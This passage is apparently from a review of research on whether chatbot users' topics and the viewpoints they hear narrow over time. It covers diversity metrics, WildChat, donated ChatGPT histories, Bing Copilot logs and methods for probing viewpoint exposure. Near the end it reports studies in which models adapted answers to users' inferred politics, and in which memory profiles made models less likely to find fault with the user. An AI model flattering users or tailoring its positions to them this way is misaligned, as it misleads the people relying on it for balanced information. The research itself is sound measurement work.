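In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, this happens when the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the number of users, the model's trust in each user, and each user's trust in the model. In their simulations, 100 artificial people repeatedly consulted an authority that had learned its views from them, and opinions converged on all four topics tested. They treat a loss of diversity as an early sign of this process.

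They looked for that sign in WildChat, a public dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people held with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations whose first 75 characters matched those of more than 75 others, because most of these came from software using the site for free access to the models. Qiu and colleagues describe WildChat as free of self-selection bias. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella disagree because its users chose an unusual interface and are probably more technical than most.

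A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, and clustering software arranged the 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad clusters near the root. GPT-4o-mini then picked out the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion, which the study calls value-laden. The main measure, lineage diversity, is

D = (log|T| − log E[|T| / |T_uv|]) / log|T|

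Here |T| is the size of the whole tree, |T_uv| is the size of the smallest cluster that contains both of two randomly drawn concepts u and v, and E is the average over such pairs. D is 1 if no pair shares a cluster smaller than the whole tree, and 0 if all concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, D would be 0.5 if every pair's smallest shared cluster had 1,000 concepts.

Algebraically, this is the logarithm of the Leinster–Cobbold measure at q = 2, divided by log|T|, with 1/|T_uv| as the similarity of two concepts. That similarity drops very quickly as the smallest cluster containing both concepts grows. It is only 0.01 for a cluster of 100 members, so identical and nearly identical pairs largely determine the score. In a tree of 5.4 million concepts, if 1% of pairs were identical and the rest unrelated, D would be about 0.3.

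Omar's topics would broaden by this measure. A cluster containing six equally large subfields is at least six times the size of each, so two concepts from different subfields are at most a sixth as similar as two concepts whose smallest shared cluster is a whole subfield. Lineage diversity uses the tree, but it gives little weight to all six subfields belonging to programming.

#### Trends and kinks

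Qiu and colleagues first tested whether the diversity of all users' messages, pooled together, fell over time. They then used a regression kink design to test whether new model versions affected diversity. They fitted one curve to diversity before the date the website switched versions and another after it, and checked whether the slope changed at that date. Most other influences on diversity, such as growth in the number of users, change smoothly, so a sudden change in slope at the switch suggests that the new version caused it. The data covered three usable switches, two for GPT-3.5-turbo and one for GPT-4.

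The diversity of value-laden concepts in GPT-4 conversations fell over time, and the slope turned downwards at all three version switches. The researchers also looked for changes within individuals by running regressions on heavy users, with 181 to 272 people depending on the measure. The regressions estimated how a user's diversity changed with each additional version switch, controlling for the user's identity, calendar time, language, amount of data and other factors.

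The table shows where the six measures disagree. An asterisk means p < 0.05.

| Measure | GPT-3.5-turbo, trend over time | Bend at the switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | Change within users per switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity, value-laden concepts | Up* | Down* | Down (p = 0.07) |
| Lineage diversity, all conversations | Down* | Down* | Down (p = 0.50) |
| Lineage diversity, repeated messages removed | Up* | Not significant (p = 0.15) | Down (p = 0.35) |
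| Depth diversity, value-laden concepts | Down* | Down (p = 0.41) | Down (p = 0.98) |
| Topic entropy, value-laden concepts | Not significant (p = 0.09) | Up (p = 0.06) | Down* |
| Jaccard distance, value-laden concepts | Up* | Down (p = 0.63) | Down* |

Depth diversity measures how high in the tree two random concepts meet. Topic entropy uses clusters cut from the tree as topics, each containing at most 1% of all concepts. Jaccard distance measures how little two conversations overlap in these same topics.

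The GPT-3.5-turbo trend falls for all conversations but rises for value-laden concepts. Software sending nearly identical text probably causes this reversal, because the trend also rises when the researchers remove only the repeated messages and keep every kind of concept. Lineage diversity is very sensitive to such text. The reversal therefore probably doesn't mean that users' political and religious interests broadened while their other interests narrowed.

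The estimated change within users is negative on all six measures but significant on only two, topic entropy and Jaccard distance. Both use the same topics, so they are not independent evidence. Qiu and colleagues also consider them secondary because they don't account for how topics are related in the tree. Topic entropy falls by an estimated 0.106 per switch, or about 7% fewer effective topics if the entropy is in bits and 10% if it is in nats.

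In the same regressions, both measures also fell with calendar time (p < 0.001). This is closer to evidence of narrowing than the pooled trends are, although it covers only value-laden topics among a few hundred heavy users.

Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They could not rule out all other influences that change over time, and they are not certain why diversity dropped at the switches. Users may have moved some kinds of work from one OpenAI model to the other, or to other companies' models, although rival releases did not coincide with the switches. The GPT-4 data have a four-month gap. OpenAI may not have trained on these conversations, so their argument depends on the conversations resembling ChatGPT use in general.

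An exploratory analysis found that diversity fell with use among heavy users but rose with use among light users. The researchers suspect that light users who got little from the model stopped using it. They recommend randomized experiments and think AI companies are best placed to run them.

### Labelling errors, refits and leftovers

Labelling errors usually make a change look smaller. If a labeller filed 10% of Omar's programming conversations under baking and 10% of his baking conversations under programming, his late entropy across the two topics would be 0.68 bits instead of 0.47, while his early entropy would stay at 1.00. A constant error rate is unlikely to reverse a trend. In the Wikipedia benchmark, about 18% of the sentences a researcher checked had nothing to do with their assigned topic, but this rate varied little between collections, so Su and colleagues did not expect the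 errors to affect the rankings.

An error rate that changes over time is worse than a constant one because it can create a false trend. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked two of their classifiers against 194 conversations that one of them had labelled by hand. The classifier for work, coursework and personal use was 88% accurate. The other flagged conversations in which users expressed feelings or reflections, but only 35% of the conversations it flagged belonged in that category. Its estimate of the share of such conversations grew to about a fifth of the total in every country. A topic label with errors like these would need separate checks early and late in the history.

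Fitting a new set of topics to each window causes a different problem, because a new list might split programming into three topics where the old one had one. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella faced this problem between countries and matched their four separate lists by keywords in the topic names, but some names fitted several themes. In *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025), a language model goes through clusters one by one and adds a topic only when no existing one fits. If an analyst did this in date order, later conversations would have more topics available, which could look like broadening.

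It is safer to fit one list of topics to all the time windows together and then label every conversation with it. Each window should contribute the same number of conversations to the fit, or the busiest period may get the most detailed topics.

Most methods also leave some conversations without a useful topic. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) classified 10% to 13% of the conversations in three public datasets as "No Clear Task". In the four-country study, clustering left out 5% to 9% of each country's conversations. These were typically very short, off-topic, multilingual or full of code.

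Suppose 90 of a user's 100 conversations fall about evenly into four topics and the other ten fit none of them. She has 4 effective topics if the analyst drops the ten, 4.8 if the analyst groups them into one topic, and 6.1 if each counts as its own topic. The ten conversations matter because they may include her most unusual questions, which could be the first to disappear if her range of topics narrows.

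### Users who write in several languages

Embeddings can group texts by language as well as by meaning. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) compared sentences and their translations using embeddings from LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model without extra training for this task. In 36.2% of comparisons, a sentence was closer to a different text than to its own translation. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) also found that multilingual-e5-large, a dedicated embedding model, strongly separates texts by language.

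If clustering separates messages by language as well as topic, a user who discusses four topics equally, each half in Hindi and half in English, could appear in eight clusters and have 3 bits of entropy instead of 2. If she later discussed the same four topics only in English, her number of topics would appear to halve.

Dropping the conversations in one language is a poor solution, because people use different languages for different subjects. In the Indian sample, 89% of conversations that asked ChatGPT to carry out a task were in English, compared with 69% of those expressing feelings or reflections. Within the same topic, the median gap was only 0.8 percentage points across each country's 15 largest expressive topics. Dropping the non-English conversations would remove a disproportionate share of those on personal topics. It would also be hard to do accurately, because the language detector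 often misidentifies Hindi and Urdu written in the Latin alphabet.

Qiu and colleagues avoided this by having the language model list concepts in English whatever the conversation's language, but the result then depends on the quality of the translation. Another option is an embedding model built to compare texts across languages. Hanley and Durumeric (2025), in *Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings*, trained one in which different subsets of the dimensions give different levels of detail. This would suit the split between fields and subfields, but they developed the model for news and social media posts, and it may perform differently on conversations with an assistant.

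### Checks to report

A study of narrowing should publish enough for readers to see whether its result depends on how it defined topics:

1. Entropy at two or more levels of the same topic tree, split into the part across fields and the part within them.
2. At least one similarity-weighted measure, computed with two embedding models and several similarity scales.
3. Results from a single topic list fitted to equal samples from every window, repeated with fewer and more topics and with different random seeds.
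4. Labelling accuracy against human labels, separately for early and late windows and for each major language.
5. The effective number of topics with leftover conversations dropped, combined into one topic, and counted separately.
6. The trend with and without repeated messages, and before and after translating everything into one language.
7. Every measure the researchers computed, with the main one chosen before they saw the results.

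A user's topics may narrow at one level of detail and widen at another, as Omar's do. The study should then report the range across fields and the range within them separately, rather than average them into one result.

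## What real histories show so far

Few studies have followed individual users for long enough to see whether their topics narrow, and the results conflict. Topics became more varied among 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories but less varied among nearly 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. In the public WildChat dataset, the direction depended on how active the users were. Neither of the two studies behind these results reports adjusting for the number of conversations in each time window, so both trends could partly reflect changes in how much people used the assistant.

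### Donated ChatGPT histories

Karnam and colleagues collected their donations through Prolific between July 2025 and January 2026. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. They requested their full histories from OpenAI under European data protection law and received $5 for the conversations. Half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, France and Spain. The dataset, InVivoGPT, holds 138,231 conversations and 825,672 turns, where a turn is one user message and the answer to it.

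GPT-4o wrote a short description of each conversation's main topic. Clustering software grouped the descriptions into 99 topics, which two of the researchers merged into 40. The average Shannon diversity of a user's topics rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. That is a rise from 2.7 to 5.5 effective topics if the figures are in nats, or from 2.0 to 3.2 if they are in bits.

The labels were correct for 70% of a sample of 50 conversations, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. Errors on this scale inflate measured diversity. If 30% of a user's conversations were mislabelled, split evenly among three neighbouring topics, someone who only ever asked about one subject would score 0.94 nats, almost as much as the average donor in May 2024. The measured level of diversity is therefore unreliable, though a constant error rate would not by itself make it rise.

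Growing use is a more serious problem, because measured entropy is too low when a window contains few conversations. A user with eight equally common topics would score 1.14 nats on average in a month with four conversations, and 1.83 in a month with 16. If the reported figures are monthly and in nats, a fourfold increase in use could explain the whole rise even if interests didn't change. The donors averaged about 20 conversations a month, but a minority of heavy users raised that average, and many donors may have had much quieter months early on.

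The users included in the average may also have changed over time, since people start using ChatGPT at different dates. The researchers recruited current users, so the data exclude anyone who ran out of uses for ChatGPT and left.

### Suggestions that users followed

Karnam and colleagues also studied who steered the conversations. They counted a suggestion whenever ChatGPT ended an answer with a follow-up question or a request for more information, and they used GPT-4o to judge whether the user's next message followed it. In conversations with more than one turn, ChatGPT made no suggestion in 57.1% of turns. Users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of turns and did not follow one in 24.6%, so they followed about 43% of the suggestions they received.

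The share of conversations with at least one followed suggestion rose from about 11% before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 to almost 50% afterwards. Conversations with followed suggestions also became longer, which gave users more chances to follow one. Users were most likely to follow suggestions when they treated ChatGPT as a companion (42% of such conversations) and least likely when they treated it as an adviser (25%).

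Suggestions could cause system-driven narrowing if they kept leading users back to familiar subjects, but these figures do not show whether this happens. A user who tells ChatGPT the size of her oven when asked counts as having followed a suggestion, even though the subject hasn't changed. The measured diversity of topics also rose over the same period, but each conversation has only one topic label, so a suggestion that moved a conversation from recipes to nutrition would probably not affect the diversity figure.

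### Bing Copilot and WildChat

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, used Microsoft's logs of Bing Copilot, the assistant attached to its search engine, from the English-language interface between January and September 2024. The logs do not mark anyone's first conversation, so the researchers dropped everyone who appeared in the first three months and treated the rest as new users. They then sampled about 250 people for each number of active days, from one to 50 or more. The resulting sample has 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations, and heavy users make up a much larger share of it than of Bing Copilot's actual users.

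Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days on Copilot, up to the first 50, into quarters. For someone active on 20 days, the first quarter is the first five of those days and the last quarter is the final five, however many weeks lie between them. They excluded people with fewer than four active days. GPT-4o-mini labeled each conversation with one of nine intents, such as summarization or looking up a fact, and one of 30 domains, such as law and politics.

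The researchers counted the distinct intents and domains in each person's first and last quarters. They compared the two quarters with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average change within users differs from zero, and applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter significance threshold when there are many tests. Both counts fell significantly, by about 10% to 30%, among people active on 1–10 days, 11–25 days and 26 or more days.

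The shares of most intents and domains within users' histories changed little. A falling count with fairly steady shares suggests that users either gave up some occasional uses or had fewer conversations in the last quarter. The quarters have similar numbers of active days but not necessarily of conversations, and a small difference in conversations can greatly change a light user's count. If a user's conversations are equally likely to fall in any of the 30 domains, five conversations cover 4.7 domains on average and four cover 3.8, a drop of 19%. Hicke and Tomlinson tracked conversations per day but do not report adjusting the counts for it.

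They repeated the analysis on WildChat with data up to August 2024. Users active on up to 25 days pursued more distinct intents and domains over time, while more active users showed no significant change. This result is less reliable than the Copilot one because WildChat has no accounts and identifies users by scrambled internet address, which several people in a household or office may share. New people at an address could add topics, making it look as if one person's interests had broadened. The researchers removed addresses with more than 161 conversations or with more than three countries, states or languages, but a shared family connection would pass that filter.

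In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) found signs of both narrowing and broadening in an earlier part of WildChat. They studied 2,032 people who each had at least ten conversations over at least 15 days, and included only conversations that opened with a task for the model. As people gained experience, each opening request became more similar to the ones just before it. This trend disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of each person's conversations. Shuffling doesn't change the number of conversations, so heavier use cannot explain the trend.

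Yet the same people kept making new kinds of request at a steady rate, about two for every three conversations. Both results could occur if someone's requests were all new but increasingly about one field, such as programming. The steady rate is well supported only for short histories, since half of these people had 14 conversations or fewer.

### Company figures and population trends

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) has newer data on individuals, from a 0.1% sample of accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many of 53 task categories.

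This doubling is not evidence against narrowing, because OpenAI counts every category a user has ever tried, and that total can never fall. Suppose someone tries six kinds of task in her first month and then two a month, one of them new each time. After six more months her total has doubled to 12, although her monthly range has fallen by two thirds. A monthly count, adjusted for the number of messages, would be more informative.

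Anthropic's March report (2026) on a week of Claude use compares groups of users rather than following individuals. The ten most common tasks made up 20.7% of use among people who had signed up at least six months earlier and 22.2% among newer users. The difference is small, and a group of specialists in many different fields would also have a low share. Anthropic warns that early adopters are self-selected and that the data exclude people who have stopped using Claude.

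Most other figures combine all of a product's users, and combined use can narrow while individual use broadens, or the reverse. In Bing Copilot, simple fact lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations between April and September 2024, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Overall use became less dominated by one purpose, even though individual users pursued fewer purposes. Hicke and Tomlinson attribute the population trends to newcomers with different habits. In WildChat, text generation grew from 22.8% to 55.3% of conversations. This made overall use more concentrated, even though less active users tried more things.

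Population figures also depend on which products they include. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations on Claude's consumer platform in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026. Anthropic attributes this drop partly to programming work moving to its interface for developers, and partly to less coursework and more personal use. OpenAI (2026) notes that its first-quarter figures exclude Codex, its coding agent, which is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. A programmer who switched to Codex would seem, from her ChatGPT history, to have dropped a topic, even if she programmed as much as before.

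Topics also vary with the time of year and the day of the week. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Comparing April with May, or weekends with weekdays, could therefore show a change in topics that is unrelated to any long-term trend.

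*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) found a growing share of self-expression, such as personal reflection and role play, in 37,845 Australian WildChat conversations. Its data run to July 2025, but Hicke and Tomlinson stopped at August 2024 because software began sending WildChat huge numbers of near-identical prompts after that. Across the full dataset, 39% of conversations share their first 500 characters with at least 99 others. Australian conversations may have been less affected, but WildChat trends after August 2024 need checking for these prompts. OpenAI also publishes regularly updated topic shares for personal ChatGPT accounts, covering July 2024 to September 2026, but these too describe users as a whole, not individuals.

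### Possible explanations for the conflict

Hicke and Tomlinson applied the same topic labels and the same counts to Copilot and WildChat, so neither the labels nor the counts can explain why those two results differ. Both could still affect a comparison between Copilot and the donated ChatGPT histories.

Whether a study counts topics or measures their entropy could reverse its result. Suppose a user spends 75% of her conversations on one topic and 5% on each of five others, and later divides her conversations evenly among four topics. Her topic count falls from six to four, but her entropy rises from 0.96 to 1.39 nats. Karnam and colleagues report Shannon diversity, which is based on entropy, while Hicke and Tomlinson report counts, so both results could be right.

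The difference in topic schemes is a weaker explanation. The 30 Copilot domains are not much coarser than the 40 ChatGPT topics, and the Copilot counts fell for both the domains and the nine intents.

Copilot was attached to a search engine, and about half or more of its conversations were fact lookups. Someone might try writing poems or making images in the first week and then settle on search. ChatGPT and WildChat users came to a general chatbot and may have had less reason to settle on one purpose. This difference between the products fits the direction of all three results, but the users also differed in many other ways.

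**Period and stage of use.** The Copilot histories begin close to first use and last six months at most, while the donated histories span almost two years on average. People might experiment at first, drop most of what they tried, and slowly find new uses later. If so, their use would narrow in the first six months and broaden over the following year. Karnam and colleagues could test this by analysing only the first six months of each donor's history.

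**Minimum activity.** The falls in Copilot appear in every activity group, including the most active, so a 100-conversation minimum would probably not turn them into rises. But the donors also had to be using ChatGPT in 2025 or later. If people tend to leave when they run out of uses, the donors will include an unusually large share of people who kept finding new ones.

**Model releases.** Diversity among the donors rose markedly after the release of GPT-4o, which added voice and could handle images. The share of role play was 186% higher in GPT-4o conversations than in GPT-3.5 conversations, the share of health questions was 33% higher, and the share of programming was 52% lower. The new abilities may have given many users new uses at about the same time. The evidence from WildChat is mixed. Zhu and colleagues found that 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to phrase their requests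 more variably, but Qiu and colleagues found that the diversity of value-laden concepts began to fall at version switches. Neither finding concerns the overall range of topics, and the 246 people chose to try the new model.

Changes in the volume of use could push the two results in opposite directions. More use would raise the donors' measured entropy, and fewer conversations per active day would lower the Copilot counts. An increase in use is plausible, since OpenAI found that new users send 50% more messages after six months. Volume is also the easiest explanation to test. Researchers could draw the same number of conversations from every window and fit a separate trend for each user.

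Anyone can run these checks on WildChat, because Hicke and Tomlinson have released their code and labels. Only the original team can run them on the donated histories, because it does not share the conversations, and it plans to delete them within three years of finishing the project. Until someone runs the checks, the ChatGPT rise and the Copilot fall are weak evidence about how far people's interests changed.

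### Comparing the sources of data

| | Donated exports (InVivoGPT) | Public logs (WildChat) | Company logs (Bing Copilot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average history | 461 conversations over 714 days | 1.8 conversations over 2.2 days | 68 conversations within six months |
| Selection | Paid volunteers with long histories | People who sought out a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers | Random sample of new users, weighted towards heavy use |
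| Awareness of being studied | Conversations mostly took place before the request to donate | Users agreed in advance to share every conversation | No separate recruitment for the study |
| How researchers identify a user | ChatGPT account | Scrambled internet address | Logins and cookies |
| Memory | Available from April 2024, but not part of the analysis | None | Not reported |

Donated exports are the best of the three for studying long histories. Only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million users meet the minimum that Karnam and colleagues set for their donors. A sample of 300 of these users had 2.6 turns per conversation, compared with 6.0 in the donated histories. But some exports are short. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analysed full exports from 36 American undergraduates, who averaged 45 conversations each. That is too few to show a reliable trend in entropy when divided into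 monthly windows.

Donation also reduces observer effects, which are changes in behavior caused by knowing someone is watching. WildChat users knew beforehand that researchers would collect their conversations, so they may have avoided private subjects. Most donors' conversations predate the study, but donors could still have deleted embarrassing chats before exporting their data, and people with sensitive histories may have declined to take part.

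Company logs avoid most of these problems, but few outsiders can use them. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), an overview of research on extended AI use, notes that chatbot companies own much of the data from natural use. It adds that such logs are more realistic than laboratory studies but are not designed to show what caused a change in behaviour.

None of these studies measured the effect of memory. WildChat had no stored profiles, so it can only show how people's topics change without them. It could be a useful baseline if its users were more typical. The donated histories cover a period in which ChatGPT had memory, but OpenAI launched saved memories only the month before GPT-4o and its voice features, just as measured diversity began to rise. Memory may have slowed that rise, contributed to it or made no difference.

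The studies also don't show whether viewpoints narrow, because they measure diversity only by the subject or purpose of a conversation. The Copilot study groups law and politics into one domain, and InVivoGPT groups politics and history into one topic. Researchers could count the positions the assistant described, since both WildChat and the donated exports include its answers. But users seldom ask the same question twice in the same words, so a change in the answers could come from a change in the question.

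## Diversity of the viewpoints a user encounters

Viewpoint diversity is how many positions on a contested question the assistant showed the user, and how evenly it covered them. A user can ask about twenty subjects a month and still hear only one side of each, so an analyst needs the assistant's answers as well as the user's questions. For each contested question, the analyst works out the share of the answers' content that went to each position over a time window, then compares these shares with a reference set. The reference set lists the positions people hold on the question and usually gives the share each should receive.

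Suppose Lena asks about the congestion charge, and a poll finds that 40% of people in her city want to introduce it, 30% want to reject it, 20% want to exempt traders and 10% want to improve the buses first. Over three months, the assistant's answers give 70% of their space to introducing the charge, 20% to rejecting it, 10% to exempting traders and none to improving the buses first. Coverage, the fraction of listed positions that appear at all, is 3 in 4. The entropy of Lena's exposure is 1.16 bits, or 2.2 effective positions, compared with 1.85 bits, or 3.6 effective positions, for the poll.

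A third measure, distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. Here it is 0.3, so 30% of the space would have to move to other positions to match the poll. The last row of the table shows why distance is useful.

| | Introduce | Reject | Exempt traders | Buses first | Coverage | Entropy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4 in 4 | 1.85 bits | 0 |
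| Lena's exposure | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 3 in 4 | 1.16 bits | 0.3 |
| Same shares, reversed | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3 in 4 | 1.16 bits | 0.6 |

Lena's answers overstate the most popular position, while the reversed answers omit it and promote the least popular one. Distance is the only measure that distinguishes the two cases. But coverage and entropy require only a list of positions, so analysts who disagree about what share each position should get can still agree on whether a user's exposure has narrowed.

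### Who lists the viewpoints

A language model can quickly produce the list of positions, but it may omit the same ones that the assistant omits. *Argument Collapse* (2026) instead built its reference set from arguments that human writers made in published debates, including some in the *New York Times*, and grouped similar arguments into clusters. Even when prompted for diverse answers, models typically covered only about half of the human clusters of main arguments, from 50% for Claude to 55% for Gemini.

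Yet counting only which side each answer took would have shown almost no difference between the models and the humans. Under the same prompts, 49.6% of the models' answers supported the proposition under debate, compared with 49.7% of the human answers. Answers can therefore be evenly split between for and against while leaving out many of the reasons people give for either side.

The models also produced arguments that no human in the sample had made. Depending on the model, only 48% to 60% of their main arguments in the *New York Times* debates overlapped substantially with a human one. An analyst has to decide whether to count the rest as new viewpoints. Counting them would reward a model for inventing positions that nobody holds, but excluding them would penalize it for good arguments that the human writers missed.

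As with topics, the measured diversity of viewpoints depends on how finely they are divided. *More Is Not More* (2026) extracts individual opinions from answers and groups them into clusters. For a question about why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women, the extracted opinions include upbringing, threatened status and a habit of mistaking assertiveness for aggression. These could be three viewpoints or three parts of one explanation. A study should fix its rule for separating viewpoints before it compares windows, since a finer rule later in the history would look like broadening.

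### Equal space, expert opinion or public opinion

The choice of standard can change the conclusion drawn from the same answers. Suppose 80% of transport economists favour introducing the charge, 10% would reject it, and 5% hold each of the other two positions. The distance from Lena's exposure is then 0.15 to expert opinion, 0.30 to public opinion and 0.45 to equal space for all four positions.

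Giving each position equal space is easy to apply and protects minority views, but the result depends on how the analyst divides up the positions. If "reject it" is one of four positions, splitting it into "reject it for now" and "reject it forever" would raise the share of space that opponents should get from 25% to 40%.

Using public opinion avoids this problem if a good poll exists, but the analyst still has to choose between the opinion of the city, the country or the world. Models do not reliably match any of these. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) reviews studies in which models tended to reflect the dominant assumptions of Western, educated and rich societies, and concludes that it is unclear how well models match whole populations.

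Expert opinion is the best of the three for factual questions, and equal space works badly for them. Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism, so an answer that gave each side half the space would mislead the reader, yet it would score 1 bit, the maximum for two positions. An answer that gave 95% of the space to the finding and 5% to the rival claim would be better but would score only 0.29 bits. An assistant that switched to this less diverse answer would appear to narrow its users' viewpoints when it was correcting a mistake.

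Experts don't have the authority to settle questions of value, and many public disputes mix these with questions of fact. In a dispute over a congestion charge, for example, evidence can show whether the charge reduces traffic, but whether shopkeepers should pay for cleaner air is a question of values. An analyst can judge the factual part of the dispute by accuracy and the rest by the range of positions the user encounters.

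AI companies may prefer another standard, the user's own wishes. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company's product should start from a middle position but reflect conservative views for a user who wants that. An assistant that followed this policy would show some users a narrower range of viewpoints at their request. Whether this narrowing harms them is a separate question from how to measure it.

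### Mention, endorsement and belief

If an assistant describes all four positions on the congestion charge to Lena but recommends the same one every time, her exposure is complete when measured by mentions but has an entropy of zero when measured by endorsements. A study should report both distributions, because a fall in the diversity of mentions means that positions disappeared from the answers, while a fall in the diversity of endorsements means that the advice became more uniform.

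Endorsement also comes in degrees. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) labels each answer in a simulated debate by which side the model took on the proposition and by whether it challenged, qualified, accepted or amplified the user's argument. Together, the two labels identify answers in which the model concedes a point without changing sides.

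A user also doesn't necessarily come to believe what she reads. Lena might disagree with a one-sided answer, or know the other positions from the local newspaper. Elbouanani and colleagues cite experiments in which messages written by language models changed people's policy preferences, so one-sided answers could have an effect. Measuring exposure can't show whether they did, which would require surveying users' opinions before and after they read the answers.

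### Probe questions for rare subjects

Most conversations with an assistant don't involve contested questions. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) collected two weeks of everyday use from 38 students and found 53 topics, about three of which concerned politics. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) cites a September survey in which 11% of registered American voters said they used chatbots for election information.

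Qiu and colleagues classified 2.5% of concepts in WildChat as value-laden. If the same share of conversations touched contested questions, a user with 20 conversations a month would have about six such conversations a year, probably on different questions. Six answers are far too few to estimate how often each position appears, let alone whether those frequencies are changing.

The analyst can fill the gap with probe questions, which the researcher asks under the user's stored profile:

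1. Choose perhaps 20 contested questions, write a reference set for each, and fix the wording.
2. Ask each question at least ten times, in chats that use the profile but add nothing to it. A temporary chat in ChatGPT can do this if personalization stays on.
3. Compute coverage, entropy and distance for each question.
4. Repeat the same questions every few months.

The second step matters because an ordinary chat about abortion could enter the profile and change later answers. Answers also vary by chance, so repetition is important. A position that appears in 10% of answers has a 35% chance of not appearing in a sample of ten.

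Probes measure how the assistant answers questions with fixed wording, but real users choose their own words. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested how much wording matters, using ten models and ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model, and in 4.2% for the three closed models.

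Two users with identical profiles could get different answers about immigration because they use different terms. Neutrally worded probes would miss this, so it makes sense to run a second set in the user's own vocabulary, taken from earlier conversations. Comparing the answers to the two sets would show how much of the tilt in viewpoint comes from wording.

### Why each question needs its own figure

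Suppose an assistant always takes the left-wing side on rent control and the right-wing side on policing, and a user asks about the two equally often. The pooled answers divide evenly between left and right and have an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum, even though the user has heard only one side of each issue.

As with turnover between two windows, if each question has the same number of answers, the pooled entropy is the average entropy within questions plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. Here the average is 0 and the divergence is 1 bit, so all of the apparent diversity comes from differences between questions. The average within questions is the figure to report, together with the lowest values, because the average can be high even if a user gets balanced answers on nineteen issues and propaganda on the twentieth.

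Effects differ by issue. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' data, loaded terms moved the models' average position by 1.10 points on a five-point scale for the war in Gaza, but by only 0.28 points for immigration. Averaging across users can also mislead, since answers that move left for some people and right for others may average out to no change.

### When answers follow the user's politics

Researchers have mostly compared an assistant's answers at one point in time, with and without information about the user. *MemBubble* (2026), which examines how memory reduces the diversity of answers to open-ended tasks, also uses fixed histories. Such comparisons can show that information about the user skews the answers, but not whether the skew grows as the history gets longer.

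A user's questions can be one-sided even when the assistant has no profile of them. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, compared people who researched political issues through ordinary web search with people who used conversational search built on a language model. The people using conversational search asked more questions that favoured their existing views, and did so even more when the model's answers agreed with those views. Models have changed a great deal since then, but the result is a reason to record users' questions as well as the answers they receive.

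#### Two weeks of real use

Jain and colleagues tested whether a model would infer a person's politics from ordinary use and adapt to them. For two weeks, 38 American students brought their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini, in one continuous conversation, and averaged 90 queries each. Seventeen called themselves liberal or very liberal, ten moderate, and eleven conservative or very conservative.

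For each of ten subjects, such as abortion, taxes and immigration, the researchers then had either GPT-4.1 Mini or Claude Sonnet 4 explain one policy that the government could adopt. The model answered once with the student's conversation in its prompt and once without. Students saw the two answers side by side and rated how closely each matched their political views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar).

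The conversation alone made no significant difference. Its estimated effect was 0.18 points for Claude (p = 0.44) and −0.04 for GPT-4.1 Mini (p = 0.78). Answers were closer to the student's views when the model had inferred the student's politics more accurately. To measure this accuracy, each model described the student's views, and the student rated the description from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model declined to guess. Each extra point went with an answer 0.20 points closer to the student's views for Claude and 0.12 points closer for GPT-4.1 Mini, a difference of about 0.4 and 0.24 points between no guess and a very accurate one. Claude's descriptions were at least somewhat accurate for 45% of the students, and GPT-4.1 Mini's for 71%.

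These effects are modest and could be partly spurious. The regression controls for gender and for being liberal, but not for whether students with accurate descriptions also rated the answers *without* context more highly. They might have done so if their views were close to the model's usual ones and therefore easier to guess, which would inflate the estimate. A comparison within each student would be more convincing.

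Students gave the two answers different ratings in 48% of pairs. Some of these differences are ordinary variation rather than an effect of context, because the models' settings allowed answers to vary at random. The study had no pairs in which both answers lacked context, so the share due to context is unknown.

The test also measured how closely the answers resembled the student's views, not how diverse they were. Each answer described a single policy, so it had little room to present several positions. The political test used the raw conversation, although CJR describes the study as a comparison with and without memory. The researchers used short memory profiles in a separate test of personal advice, where the profiles made three of five models much more likely to find no fault with the user. Jain and colleagues did not study whether any of this changed the students' beliefs.

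#### A test with ChatGPT's own memory

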